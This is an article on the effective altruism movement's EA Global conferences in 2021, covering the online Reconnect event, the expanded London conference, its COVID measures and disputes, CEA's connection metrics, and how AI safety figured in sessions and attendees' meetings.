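# EA Global in 2021: the virtual Reconnect conference and the return to London

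## Meeting online: EA Global Reconnect, March 2021

EA Global is the main conference series of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good, chiefly through donations and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity based in Oxford, organises the series. In 2021 it held an online conference, Reconnect, on 20–21 March, and a London conference on 29–31 October, the first in-person EA Global since the COVID-19 pandemic began.

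Effective altruists disagree about how to do the most good. Some give to health charities in poor countries, while others work against factory farming. By 2021 a growing number held some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Much of the movement's interest in AI safety (work to prevent harm from advanced AI) comes from longtermism.

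An EA Global conference lasts two or three days and consists of talks, workshops and many one-to-one meetings, which attendees arrange through an app. Anyone can apply, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) decides who comes. CEA's *EA Global* (2020) page describes the audience as people who understand EA's core ideas well and are "taking significant actions based on those ideas". Local organisers also run EAGx conferences, with CEA's funding and support, for a broader and more regional audience.

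West, Mayhew and Wise, who handled admissions for the San Francisco conference planned for 2020, explained why they chose attendees by reading applications. They had considered high prices, first come first served, and a lottery, but thought none of these would get the places to the people who could best use them. They acknowledged that the typical rejected applicant was now "a dedicated EA doing valuable things", whereas a few years earlier it had been someone barely involved in EA. They had once rejected someone who, less than two years later, was working at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA causes.

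### From a thousand people to a video call

The shortage of places was partly CEA's choice. EA Global at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 received 2,152 applications and drew just over 1,000 people. Amy Labenz, who produced the event, called it a success overall, and attendees rated it 6.1 out of 7. But so much was going on at once that people had few experiences in common. Popular workshops overflowed, while some of the recorded talks drew so few people that the speakers felt uncomfortable. Labenz wondered whether a simpler or smaller event would have taken less of her staff's time. West and colleagues recalled that attendees had complained that it was too big and that they got lost in it. CEA's later conferences had 500 to 650 people, including speakers, volunteers and staff. Cost was another reason to keep them small, since larger venues were significantly more expensive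 and CEA, which subsidised the tickets, lost money on every extra attendee.

Oliver Habryka, who had directed the programme in 2016, thought the smaller size was a mistake. In a comment on the admissions post, he argued that admitting up to 50% more people was worth making some attendees uncomfortable in a crowd, and that a bigger venue would raise the cost per head by at most 15%. He also cared about common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. He thought the 2016 conference had shown the whole movement that EA was more than GiveWell-style charity evaluation, which several smaller conferences could not have done. He also worried that people treated attendance as a sign of who belonged to the movement, which gave CEA more control over membership than he was comfortable with.

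Habryka argued that a conference, like a telephone network, gains value roughly with the square of the number of people in it. One attendee, who had skipped the previous London conference because of its size, replied that in a large crowd the people she wanted to meet were harder to find and the conversations were shorter. CEA's side suspected diminishing returns and asked for evidence. Habryka said that the square law held only in part, and he was right to be cautious. Five hundred people can form 124,750 pairs and a thousand can form 499,500, about four times as many, but nobody can fit four times as many meetings into a weekend. A bigger conference does give each person more choice of whom to meet, and it has room for people who would otherwise stay at home.

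In March 2020, with less than a month's notice, CEA replaced its San Francisco conference with an online one because of the pandemic. The online conference had four hours of video a day and a virtual room for one-to-one meetings. According to *CEA's 2020 annual review*, 456 people activated a profile on the networking app. They reported an average of 4.4 new connections each, compared with 7.2 at San Francisco the year before. Their average likelihood to recommend the event to a similar person was 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, while in-person conferences usually scored between 8.2 and 8.5.

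CEA got better at running online events. It helped run EAGxVirtual, the largest EA conference up to then, which had 1,389 people from more than 60 countries and a score of 8.4. Over the whole year, CEA's six online events had 4,252 attendees, twice as many as the year before. But hours of engagement and new connections per person both stayed well below the level of in-person events, and CEA's staff noticed that viewing fell off during online events. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, Q4 2020* (2021) lists three remedies under consideration, all of which Reconnect used: shorter events, fewer talks, and more interactive sessions.

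### How Reconnect worked

Grimes (2021), in *Save the dates*, announced in January that the London conference would move from April to the end of October for "a better chance of gathering in person". Vaccination had begun in many countries, but CEA would open applications for London only when it knew how many people it could safely accommodate. In the meantime, there would be an online gathering in March for active members and people who had once been active.

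That audience was deliberately narrower than those of 2020. *CEA's plans for 2021* divided the charity's work into recruitment, retention and risk reduction. The online Student Summit of autumn 2020 had been a recruiting event, while Reconnect was for retention. CEA wanted highly engaged members (those who give themselves the top engagement ratings in the movement's survey) to get 30% more value that year from EA's discussion spaces, in part by meeting more people.

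Barry Grimes, of CEA's events team, set out the terms in February in *Apply now for EA Global*. Applicants had to have made a career plan, volunteered, or given away a significant part of their income on EA principles, now or in the past, and had to give an example. He pointed newcomers to the *EA Fellowship Weekend* a week later, an online networking event for current and past participants in the movement's reading and discussion courses. CEA also invited staff of EA organisations, and anyone who had been to EA Global more than once, to register directly on a shorter form. Attendance was free, but everyone had to pledge a level of commitment. The levels carried no privileges and were meant to reduce dropouts, since it is very easy to drop out of an online conference and people are more likely to do what they have promised than what they only intend.

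The programme had about two hours of talks a day, half as much video as in March 2020. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, Q1 2021* (2021), the staff spent more time on each of the four main sessions and scheduled them close together so that attendees could plan the rest of the weekend around them. The staff also sent speakers professional cameras, lights and microphones. EA Global's published recordings include sessions with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Toby Ord and the journalist Ezra Klein, and one on maintaining motivation.

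Most of the weekend was for conversation, and CEA ran 58 group sessions to encourage it. In one new format, people discussed the topic of a main session in groups of three or four, for three blocks of 18 minutes. Another was for "ambassadors", senior people in a field who had previously met mentees one at a time. Each could also join a private hour of very short one-to-one talks with five to seven guests chosen by CEA. About 75 local group organisers attended their own workshop.

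Under Grimes's post, one reader questioned the plan to invite lapsed members, writing that several friends fitted the description but that it was hard to see what they would get out of it. Another commenter replied that the benefit would vary enormously. The commenter thought such a person would most likely spend the weekend on "friendly-but-useless video calls", but had a small chance of a conversation that changed something important, and a larger chance if they had years of missed conversations to catch up on. Grimes added that people often drift away because other things in their lives take priority for a while, not because they have lost interest. CEA's published results do not separate lapsed members from other attendees, so outsiders cannot tell how much lapsed members benefited.

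Over the weekend, 851 people logged in to the event app, and 718 of them scheduled at least one meeting. The app recorded 4,300 hours of meetings, more than at all the 2020 events combined, partly because CEA had asked people at Reconnect to also enter meetings they had arranged on other platforms. Survey respondents reported five new connections on average, more than at any event in 2020. However, likelihood to recommend was 7.7, below both the 2020 average of 8.3 and the score for the improvised conference of the previous March. CEA said it had missed most of its goals and was "a bit disappointed", but still thought the event was worth holding.

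Attendees at Reconnect made more connections per person than at any earlier online event, yet they gave it the lowest score of any online conference for which CEA had published one. CEA's staff mentioned "Zoom fatigue", which is plausible a year into the pandemic. The audience may also have mattered, since many people at Reconnect had been to EA Global in person and could compare, whereas for many at EAGxVirtual it was their first EA event.

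### Counting connections

A few months later CEA made that number its main measure of success for events. *CEA update Q2 2021* gives three reasons. Connections were behind CEA's strongest case studies, they accounted for most of the impact in a survey of highly involved members, and attendees usually named them as the most valuable thing about an event. The model case was a junior person who meets someone senior and gets advice, mentoring or further introductions. The update also notes that such measures are "Goodhart-able", meaning that they tend to stop measuring what they should once people aim at them.

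The definition is fairly demanding. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's events team* (2021) defines a new connection as someone whom the attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour. The total for an event is then

*number of attendees × average number of new connections in the survey*

which for Reconnect comes to 851 × 5, or 4,255. If two people each name the other, the formula counts them twice, so the number of new pairs may be little more than half of that.

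CEA acknowledged a more serious problem, which is that keen attendees tend to be the ones who answer the survey, and they also meet more people. Suppose that a share *r* of *N* attendees answer and report *a* connections on average, while the others made only *b*. The formula then overestimates the total by *N*(1 − *r*)(*a* − *b*) connections. Online events are more prone to this error because fewer people answer and engagement varies more, from those who book every slot to those who watch one talk. At London in October, 74% of in-person attendees filled in the survey, compared with 39% of those online. CEA did not publish a response rate for Reconnect, but if it was also 39%, and if those who didn't answer made two connections each (a made-up figure), the true total would be about 2,700.

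The 2020 Student Summit provides some direct evidence of the gap. The app logged 1.07 meetings per student, while the average survey respondent reported six meetings and more than four new connections. Some students had booked meetings outside the app, but CEA attributed most of the difference to which students answered the survey. Because of this bias, the difference between online and in-person events is probably also larger than the survey averages suggest. In a later discussion under *How much do EAGs cost and why*, an organiser estimated that virtual conferences produce "around half the connections per person".

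In July 2021 CEA held a picnic in San Francisco in place of the full conference that COVID had ruled out. It had hoped for at least 50% more connections per person than at Reconnect, but the 191 people who came averaged 4.6, slightly fewer than Reconnect's five, so meeting in person was not enough on its own to raise the number. The picnic's connections, about 880, and Reconnect's add up to a little over 5,100, while CEA counted 6,144 for the year before the London conference. The other thousand or so must come from something else, possibly the Fellowship Weekend.

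CEA's yearly totals need the same care, because they do not cover the same events:

| Year | Estimated new connections | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8,938 | In-person events, without EAGx |
| 2020 | 15,521 | Online events, with EAGx |
| 2021 | 17,108 | Online and in-person events, without EAGx or the Coordination Forum, a 40-person meeting of people who work on building the movement |

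Total connections rose by almost three quarters when the conferences went online in 2020, but only because of EAGx. The 1,389 attendees of EAGxVirtual reported 4.9 connections each and the 526 at EAGxAsia-Pacific reported 4.4, which makes about 9,100 together. Without these two events the 2020 total is about 6,400, more than a quarter below that of 2019, and the online bias inflates even this figure. Between 2020 and 2021, including EAGx makes the rise look smaller. The table shows an increase of 10%, but with EAGx left out of both years the total grew to more than two and a half times its 2020 level. About 10,700 of the 17,108 connections in 2021 came from the October weekend in London.

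## Returning to London: doubling a conference during the pandemic

CEA opened applications for London on 1 September 2021, eight weeks before the conference. It had settled on about 500 places at The Brewery, which can hold 1,200 people in some layouts. Grimes had hoped in January to return there. Tickets cost £300 until 19 September and £400 after that, with discounts of up to 75% for people who needed them.

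The first complaint was that CEA was not being careful enough. The day after applications opened, James Fodor asked in *Concern about the EA London COVID protocol* why masks would be optional and why a negative test would be accepted in place of vaccination. CEA then made full vaccination compulsory. It left masks optional because it didn't plan to enforce mask-wearing and didn't want people to come expecting strict rules. It also pointed out that 500 people was 23% fewer than had attended the London conference in 2019.

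That reassurance was soon out of date, because the applications that arrived in September were much stronger than CEA had expected. The waiting list soon included over 300 people it called "exceptional candidates". About a month before the conference, after a week or so of meetings, CEA raised the limit to roughly 1,000. CEA said it still had to turn away or waitlist some very strong applicants.

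Lizka Vaintrob, who had just joined the events team, described the decision in a comment on *Should EA Global London 2021 have been expanded?* (2021), a critical post that an attendee published the week after the conference. She first thought the proposal was "insane", and pictured chaos at registration and a higher risk of COVID. Then she realised that she had been imagining the conference only as someone who already had a place. If CEA didn't expand the event, the people left out might lose the chance to find a funder, hire for an AI safety startup or get advice on a career decision, and nobody at the conference would notice. She argued that even if the event became a little worse for the first 500 people, admitting the others might roughly double its total value.

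On 13 October, *Join EA Global* (Grimes, 2021) announced a free online event for the same weekend. It offered streams of the main talks, 24 sessions of very short meetings, and a virtual reception and after-party. The online event welcomed newcomers to EA, whereas the London conference was for highly engaged members.

A very small team did this work. Amy Labenz had come back from parental leave in mid-April, and for much of the year she was the only full-time employee on events, with one part-time colleague and two contractors. She guessed that COVID precautions added 20–40% to the work of producing an event. CEA hired two more contractors to process admissions in the final weeks and another two for the week of the conference. It had also recruited permanent staff, but they had only just started or hadn't started yet, and recruiting them had taken time. The strain had already shown in September,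 when some key guests missed CEA's Coordination Forum because CEA had not planned for US entry restrictions to last so long.

### The precautions

Reuters reported that COVID infections in England had by then risen for five weeks in a row, and that about 1 in 50 people had the virus in the week ending 22 October, a level last seen just before the lockdown of January 2021. At that rate, a random group of 900 people in England would have included about 18 with the virus. But vaccination had made infections much less likely to lead to death, and the government did not plan another lockdown.

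Under EA Global's *COVID Protocol* (2021), everyone except a few children had to show proof of full vaccination. Attendees also had to take a rapid test within 48 hours before the event, but CEA did not ask for proof. It encouraged daily tests and gave out free ones from a nearby pub. Masks were available and "strongly encouraged", though few people wore them. Anyone who felt ill could get a refund, even if they tested negative.

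CEA added some of these measures, including the compulsory test, only after deciding to expand. It also hired part of the Barbican as a second venue, which roughly doubled the space for lunch, and put up heated marquees for one-to-one meetings. People who had registered for a conference of 500 and no longer wanted to come could get refunds for their ticket, travel and accommodation. The protocol described the new policy as "less COVID cautious". It also linked to rough estimates of the risk from different activities, made with the online calculator microCOVID, which attendees could adapt to their own plans.

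Attendees from abroad also risked having to stay in Britain for another ten days if someone they had met tested positive. They could enter the country on a foreign vaccination certificate, but it did not exempt them from self-isolation.

### The dispute over the expansion

The attendee who wrote the critical post had enjoyed the conference, was glad to have gone, and was unsure whether expanding it had been a mistake. They objected mainly to how CEA had made the decision.

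One complaint was that CEA should have foreseen the demand. EA Global had turned people away for years, and the critic would have put the chance of a long waiting list above 90%. Vaintrob replied that the team had not expected one. CEA was offering more help with travel costs than ever, which might attract people, but COVID might keep them at home, and it had little data on the net effect. She said the biggest surprise was how good the applicants were. Many of the most promising applied after the early-bird deadline, when CEA had already given away many of the places. The critic took this as evidence of a bad admissions process. Vaintrob conceded that CEA should have put more effort into forecasting and that it wished it had opened applications sooner. The critic seems to be right. Although CEA could not have known in August how strong the applicants would be, it could have decided in advance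 what to do if they were strong, and told people when they booked.

CEA conceded more on transparency. Its email to attendees had mentioned the waiting list and the advice of its COVID Advisory Board, but contained no estimate of how much the risk would rise. A well-known member of the EA Forum asked for one and got no answer for more than a week. Vaintrob agreed that CEA had not justified the decision well enough in public, and said the team had prioritized the schedule, volunteers and registration. But she rejected the charge that it had merely appealed to its board's authority, since the email had given the reason for expanding. CEA had also sent a memo to 40 community leaders and discussed the plan with about a dozen people at the Coordination Forum, and their feedback was overwhelmingly positive. But the private memo supports the author's complaint that people with close links to CEA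 could see its reasoning and ordinary attendees could not.

The author also asked what had happened to CEA's earlier case for small conferences. CEA replied privately that the movement had grown, there were more good applicants, and better software now helped people find each other. The author found these arguments reasonable but had learned of them only by sending CEA a draft of the post.

Another question was whether CEA had done enough to offset the added risk. The author reported that the marquees were well sealed, which kept people warm but trapped the air. Some attendees opened a large flap in one marquee on Friday afternoon, but it was closed that night and stayed closed. Most of the building's windows also stayed shut. Vaintrob said CEA had asked the venue to open the windows and should have pushed harder, and that it had expected the marquees to be better ventilated. She still thought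 the risk had risen by much less than 100%, because it depends mainly on how densely people are packed, and the space had grown along with the attendance.

Labenz cited a rough estimate by a member of the advisory board that the harm from COVID, beyond the risks attendees would have run anyway, was equivalent to about 1% of everything else that went into the event, mainly attendees' time. Doubling the attendance may have raised that to about 2%. CEA had therefore never regarded COVID as a major drawback, and Labenz said the team had probably worried more about logistics.

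Her figures and Vaintrob's don't fit together very well. Doubling the number of attendees doubles their total time, so if the share lost to COVID also doubles, the total loss is about four times as high and the loss per person is twice as high. That would be a rise of 100% per attendee, not "substantially less". Even so, the larger figure is still small. If 2% is anywhere near right, the expansion was easily worth it for a typical attendee, who was young and vaccinated. But the board member made the estimate only after CEA had decided, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to come. It also covered only the conference itself, and one commenter noted that the after-parties were predictable and clearly riskier.

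The last complaint was about timing. People with doubts about a plan are less likely to cancel it than to decline it in the first place, so some who had booked for a conference of 500 probably attended one of 900 that they would not have signed up for. Vaintrob accepted this and agreed that expanding late was worse than planning a larger event from the start. CEA's refunds did not make up for the trouble of cancelling. Others liked the late change. An employee of EA Funds, a project legally part of CEA, preferred an organisation that fixed its mistakes quickly to one that stuck to early commitments, and hoped that posts like this one would not make CEA more risk-averse. The post's author replied that this sounded like blaming people for criticising, and the employee softened the wording.

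Vaintrob also cited the attendee survey. Nearly 600 people had answered questions about the COVID policy and the size of the event, and most were happy with how CEA had handled things. The survey did not include people who stayed away because of COVID, and the author knew of several. Another commenter knew people who had been accepted but could not attend because they had received Sputnik V, a Russian vaccine. CEA followed the British government's list of recognised vaccines because it did not feel able to assess vaccines itself. Vaintrob said she would follow up with people who had missed the conference.

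CEA knew of about four infections that might have started at the conference, which it described as close to the normal rate for 1,000 people in the UK. The official estimate for the week to 30 October was again that about 1 in 50 people in England had the virus, according to ITV News' *Covid infection rates across UK remain at or near record levels* (2021). If an infection shows up on tests for around ten days (an assumption), about 1 person in 500 was catching the virus each day. Among 900 people, that makes five or six infections over a three-day weekend, so CEA's comparison is roughly right. But the official estimate includes infections that people never notice, while CEA could count only the cases it heard about. Many attendees took tests in order to travel home, but a test on the Sunday or Monday would usually be too early to detect an infection caught at the conference. The true number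 was probably higher than four, by an unknown amount.

### What London produced

About 900 people attended in person and 630 online, 1,530 in all. CEA streamed some of the 22 in-person sessions to the online audience.

| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | about 900 | 630 |
| Average new connections | 10.24 | 2.41 |
| Likelihood to recommend (0–10) | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Survey response rate | 74% | 39% |

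CEA's estimate of the total number of connections is therefore

*900 × 10.24 + 630 × 2.41 = 9,216 + 1,518 ≈ 10,700*

Shortly before the event, CEA had projected 11,285 connections, from 950 people in person with 8.3 each and 850 online with four each. In-person connections exceeded their projection by about 1,300, and online connections fell short by almost 1,900.

The score of 9.1 was a record, compared with 8.5 for London in 2019 and 7.8 for the improvised online conference of March 2020. Some of the rise may be because the most worried people stayed at home and those who came had waited two years to see each other. Even the critical post reported almost no logistical problems, which it called remarkable given the short notice and the lack of staff.

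These averages come only from people who chose to answer the survey, but that matters less for London than it did for Reconnect. CEA offered free books for completing the London survey, and people who answered before CEA mentioned the books did not report more connections than those who answered later. Even if in-person attendees who never answered made half as many connections as those who did, and online attendees who never answered made none, the total would still be about 8,600 connections.

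CEA attributed about 3,900 connections to the expansion, assuming that 500 people would have averaged the same 10.24 each. On that assumption, the smaller conference would have produced 5,120 connections and the gain would be about 4,100, slightly more than CEA's figure. The assumption is debatable. If a larger crowd gives each person a better choice of people to meet, as Oliver Habryka had argued, the smaller conference would have had a lower average and the gain would be larger. The average was well above the 8.3 of earlier in-person events, which is consistent with this. But CEA had also worked with the app's makers to improve it and encouraged people more strongly to arrange meetings, and attendees reported around 12 one-to-one meetings each. The effects of these changes cannot be separated from the effect of the conference's size.

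Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, doubted that the number meant much, commenting from a separate account he had set up for "perhaps-flawed frank criticism". In his simple model, junior people come to a conference to look for opportunities and senior people come with opportunities to give. If the number of juniors doubles, juniors will meet more juniors, and seniors may meet fewer seniors. Meetings between the two groups could become more or less useful, because seniors have more people to choose from but may have to talk to many more before they find a good match. Organisers could hold separate events for seniors, but then juniors would lose the meetings they need most. He thought the average attendee in London was noticeably less promising than in earlier years, but admitted he had become more senior himself, which would make any conference look that way.

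Another commenter saw little reason why more juniors would hurt anyone much if they were as promising as the old ones, and concluded that the objection must be that CEA was accepting weaker people. Even then, the commenter added, the value to 500 newcomers might outweigh the loss to the original 500. Sempere agreed that a fall in average quality was the most obvious explanation. This is compatible with CEA's surprise at how strong the waiting list was, since hundreds of people can be well worth inviting and still lower the average.

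Ollie Base, of the events team, replied that CEA basically agreed about the measure and was looking for one that showed whether connections led to anything. He also offered what he called "pretty scrappy" evidence against dilution. About 80% of attendees said they had made an important professional connection, such as a possible employer, funder or collaborator, which was about the same share as at earlier conferences. If the extra people had mostly made it harder for each other to connect, the share should have fallen. However, someone who made one such connection counts the same as someone who made five, and seniors are a minority in Sempere's model, so the conference could have become much worse for them without changing the figure. A separate result for senior attendees would have tested Sempere's objection better.

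Sempere also suggested asking people months later what had come of their connections, which Base said CEA already planned to do. Fodor, who had questioned the London protocol, and Miles Tidmarsh later ran a study of this kind on a different conference, EAGxAustralia 2023. They surveyed people before the conference and six months afterwards, and compared them with people who had not gone. They found no significant difference in how the two groups had changed, including in the number of people in EA whom they knew well enough to ask a favour. The only exception was donations, which they attributed to the wording of the question. The result is awkward for CEA because asking a favour is also CEA's own test of a connection. But the final sample was only 78 people, and a survey of that size would probably miss an effect limited to a few attendees, even if it changed their lives.

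### In person or online

People who attended the London conference online made less than a quarter as many connections as those who attended in person, and less than half as many as people at Reconnect. They still rated their event higher than Reconnect's 7.7, so people could apparently enjoy an online event more while finding it less useful.

The number was low partly because CEA kept the two audiences apart, in effect running two conferences on the same dates. During the weekend, online attendees could see only each other's profiles in the app, not those of the people attending in person, whom they might most have wanted to meet. One person who had registered for the conference in London was alarmed that a wider audience might read a profile written for a few hundred highly engaged members, and was relieved to hear of the separation. Another asked to be visible to both groups, having found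 online contacts very valuable in the past. CEA planned to let people opt in to that from the Monday after the conference.

CEA admitted that it had not put much work into the online side, and came to think that hybrid events were a bad idea in general. Speakers and attendees at the venue were too busy to talk to people online, staff had to split their attention and gave most of it to the venue, and everyone was a little more confused about how things worked. CEA thought a separate online conference would be better than the online half of a hybrid one.

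Some attendees argued for online access. One asked for a flagship online EA Global with the resources CEA had given such events in 2020. Another, who could not have travelled to London that October, had made a few valuable connections online, and listed others whom in-person conferences tend to exclude, such as people with disabilities or chronic illnesses and those caring for children or older relatives. Without an online event, such people would often have made no connections rather than 2.41. *Apply now EAGxVirtual 21-23 Oct* invited people from around the world to a fully virtual conference in October 2022, especially those who had been unable to attend in person.

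## AI safety in the sessions and in attendees' meetings

The published descriptions of talks at Reconnect and London barely mention AI safety. Attendees' accounts of their private meetings are better evidence that people discussed it.

Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky both spoke at Reconnect. Ord was working at Oxford University on how to avoid human extinction, and Karnofsky set the strategy of Open Philanthropy, which was offering grants for AI alignment research. Their backgrounds don't establish that both talked about AI, and CEA published no written record of what they said. EA Global's *Toby Ord at EA Global* (2021) and *Holden Karnofsky at EA Global* (2021) each consist of a short biography and a link to a video. CEA had not made transcripts and invited readers to help.

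Members of the EA Forum submitted questions for Ord's session beforehand and voted on them in a thread called *AMA* ("ask me anything"). None was specifically about AI, but many were about existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some other disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

One person asked about "existential security", a state in which the yearly risk of existential disaster has fallen very close to zero. Ord had estimated this risk at one in six over the next hundred years. If it stayed at one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, and disaster would come after six centuries on average. Anyone who expects a very long future must therefore believe that the risk will fall. The questioner asked for the best reasons to believe this, and whether longtermist work would still be worthwhile for someone who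 thought it very unlikely. Another reader had not found the reasons in Ord's book, *The Precipice*, very compelling.

Someone else asked whether protecting people who will live this century would be enough to justify most of the best work on existential risk. If so, much of that work would not depend on longtermism. Others asked whether the risks could be reduced without strong and lasting government policy, whether the world would need far more surveillance to stay stable as technology advances, and how people working for the distant future could tell if they were succeeding. People also asked about parenting and about Ord's investments.

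The other two sessions that CEA posted, one with Ezra Klein and one on motivation, had less to do with AI safety. Rob Wiblin interviewed Klein for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on high-impact careers. *Ezra Klein at EA Global* (2021) calls the interview the podcast's first video episode.

### The London recordings

London had 22 in-person sessions. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of EA Talks* lists ten London recordings that the podcast released in May and June 2022, and none of their descriptions mentions AI. But CEA may have held AI talks in London that it didn't record or that it published elsewhere.

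Only one of the ten descriptions is mainly about a particular catastrophic risk, nuclear war. Joan Rohlfing and Carl Robichaud argued that the main strategy for preventing the use of nuclear weapons had not adapted to current threats, and that effective altruists should prioritize the problem. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of CEA, had a fireside chat of almost an hour, but its description gives only his biography, which mentions a forthcoming book on longtermism. Podchaser's *Fireside chat* (2022) has the same text.

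Several other sessions were about getting people into useful work. Habiba Islam of 80,000 Hours ran two on career strategy, based on Karnofsky's advice that longtermists should build "aptitudes", or skills they can take from one job to another. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he gave the example of a project manager who becomes good at the job at a technology company and later uses the skill at an AI lab. Islam also planned to explain her reservations about the framework, but the session descriptions don't include them.

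Joan Gass, CEA's managing director, recommended building university EA groups full-time. In many careers people need decades to gain expertise and influence, but she thought campus work could let people in their early twenties have an outsized effect. Max Dalton urged people with jobs in research, policy or operations to mentor younger people, to build the field they would want to work in five years later. Both arguments could apply to AI safety, but no more than to other causes. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours spoke about how the movement's people and money were spread across causes.

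The same podcast list has 17 recordings from EA Global in San Francisco in July 2022, and five of them are about AI, including a workshop on forming one's own views about AI safety. None of the six recordings from London in April 2022 is about AI. The difference may have as much to do with the city, or with which talks CEA chose to publish, as with the date.

### Half an hour at a time

Much of the London conference took place in private one-to-one meetings. In-person attendees reported having about 12 each. If that was typical of all 900, and they met only with each other, there were about 5,400 meetings. At half an hour each, 12 meetings took up six hours of a person's weekend.

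These conversations become public only if someone writes about them. In CEA's *Please post reflections on EA Global* (2021), the events team asked attendees how they had prepared, what had been most valuable and what they would change. It offered $500 for any post it chose to share with everyone registered for the next conference. People who had enjoyed the weekend and had advice to pass on were probably the most likely to respond.

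One such account came from a doctoral student who was finishing his degree and wanted a postdoctoral position, or something similar, in AI safety. He was also applying for a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and wanted people who knew the field to look at his research proposal. He had been to the London conference in 2019, but this time he had a definite aim and prepared more seriously. The journey cost him almost nothing because he had flight vouchers from trips cancelled by COVID, and members of the EA groups at Yale and Georgetown let him have the eighth bed in their room.

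As soon as he had access to the event app, he looked for people at organisations that might be useful to him and booked meetings with them. Most were strangers. He met Geoffrey Irving, a leading AI safety researcher, and managers of an EA fund for long-term causes. He also ran into Victoria Krakovna, another well-known researcher in the field, and asked her a question. He bumped into friends from AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in research. Many of them were already doing good work. He came away with useful feedback on his proposal. He wrote that it was often hard to talk to senior people at academic conferences without already having a reputation, whereas at EA Global they gave him half an hour.

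He also wanted advice because his girlfriend lived in Spain, and a research job where he could do the most good would almost certainly be far away. Nobody had a solution, and he hadn't expected one, but he found it helpful to talk about. He was glad to meet Islam, who had coached him online.

He thought even one of the three days would have justified the trip. When asked what he would change, he wasn't sure, but he thought that perhaps he should have gone to the AI safety speed meeting, a session of very short one-to-one talks, and that he probably should have offered help to people newer to the field. He complained that he had once felt needlessly shut out of a conversation and that too few people wore masks. He didn't say whether he later got the grant or a position, so his account is evidence that the conference gave him access and advice, but not that it got him into the field.

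A software developer found senior people harder to reach than the student had. He had offered to mentor others and spent two days almost entirely on helping people, and his reflections don't mention AI. On the second evening he wrote to many "important" people, mainly for career advice. Almost all declined, but his conversation with the one who agreed convinced him that the people running EA were "only humans" and that he could do such things too. He wished he had asked earlier. The student may have done better because he had booked well ahead and had a specific proposal to discuss, but two cases are too few to be sure.

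The meetings depended on the app, Swapcard, which some attendees disliked. Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind who attended in person, complained in a comment on EA Global's announcement of the online event that he would have preferred a shared spreadsheet. Another attendee found it easier to arrange meetings in the app than with spreadsheets and email, perhaps because people answered faster there.

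A bigger difficulty was that some people received far more meeting requests than they could accept. One told CEA that many of the people they met asked the same questions, and that they sometimes held video calls afterwards for groups of three to five people they hadn't been able to meet. In *Help CEA plan future events and conferences*, a December 2021 discussion, a commenter said EA Global had for years pushed people to focus almost entirely on one-to-ones but was "not set up for that". CEA replied that attendees reported getting a lot of value from these meetings, and that it was looking into group meetings and shorter slots.

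In spring 2022, one very active attendee had about 101 one-to-one conversations at three EA conferences, including the next EA Global in London. *Three Reflections from 101 EA Global Conversations* reports that the vast majority were with people interested in AI safety or in building the longtermist community. One lesson was that many people were doing interesting work without being well connected. But this attendee lived in Berkeley among people who were learning alignment research, and presumably sought out similar people at the conferences, so these conversations are weak evidence of what a typical attendee discussed.

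### A field of about a hundred people

The AI safety field was small enough in 2021 for a dozen meetings to matter a great deal. Three weeks before the London conference, a new organisation called Redwood Research answered questions on the EA Forum. Its chief executive, Nate Thomas, estimated that about 100 people worldwide were doing alignment research in order to reduce existential risk. He also sketched how a field of 1,000 might look:

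| Where researchers work | Rough estimate, 2021 | Possible field of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment organisations | 30 | 500 |
| Industry labs | 30 | 300 |
| Academia | 30 | 100 |
| Independent | 10 | 50 |
| Government | 0 | 50 |

Thomas called the second set of numbers wild speculation. He favoured organisations devoted to alignment, like his own, because he thought researchers elsewhere could easily drift away from the most important problems. But he acknowledged that industry labs had the latest technology and close contact with the best machine learning researchers. He guessed that another 30 to 100 people would start working on alignment if the right institutions existed.

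Redwood had ten staff in Berkeley, and Karnofsky was one of its three board members. Its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris (2021), explained in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* that Redwood would take other researchers' ideas for aligning AI and try to make them work in practice. In its first project, Redwood took a language model that completed stories and tried to train it never to describe anyone getting injured. People would look for cases where the model failed, and Redwood would use those cases to train it further. Shlegeris did not expect this process to solve the problem for superhuman AI. He wanted to know how well the simple method worked before trying more complicated ones, including some that would give people AI tools for finding failures.

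He expected AI companies to use a safety technique if the pressure to use it was greater than the inconvenience. Redwood meant to reduce the inconvenience by working out the practical problems in advance. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 25%, and guessed that it would be 15% with twice as much good alignment research and 35% with half as much. These guesses had no explicit model behind them, but they show why people in the field were so keen to recruit.

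Neel Nanda's *My overview of the AI alignment landscape* (2021) notes that philanthropists had plenty of money for researchers with a credible case, and suggests that the field was short of researchers' time, especially that of senior researchers. One-to-one meetings use up that time. A half-hour meeting that improves a good proposal may be well worth it, but a senior researcher who gives the same introduction to twelve people separately spends most of a working day on it, which is a good argument for the group meetings that CEA was considering.

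The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and other institutions should handle advanced AI, was leaving Oxford University that year. It raised $3.8 million for the coming years from funders including Open Philanthropy, and CEA agreed to act as its fiscal sponsor, providing a legal home and operational support. Ord joined its advisory board. Independence gave GovAI more freedom in hiring, and it was looking for research fellows. Its acting director wrote that many people had made large sacrifices to enter the field, by retraining, moving across the world or giving up better-paid careers. The student in London was worried about making similar sacrifices.

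Redwood had 12 to 15 research staff by 2022, according to *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. It later became known mainly for research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. GovAI, which had started at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, stayed outside the university and moved to London. The institute closed in 2024. Ord now works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to the speaker list for EA Connect, a later EA conference.

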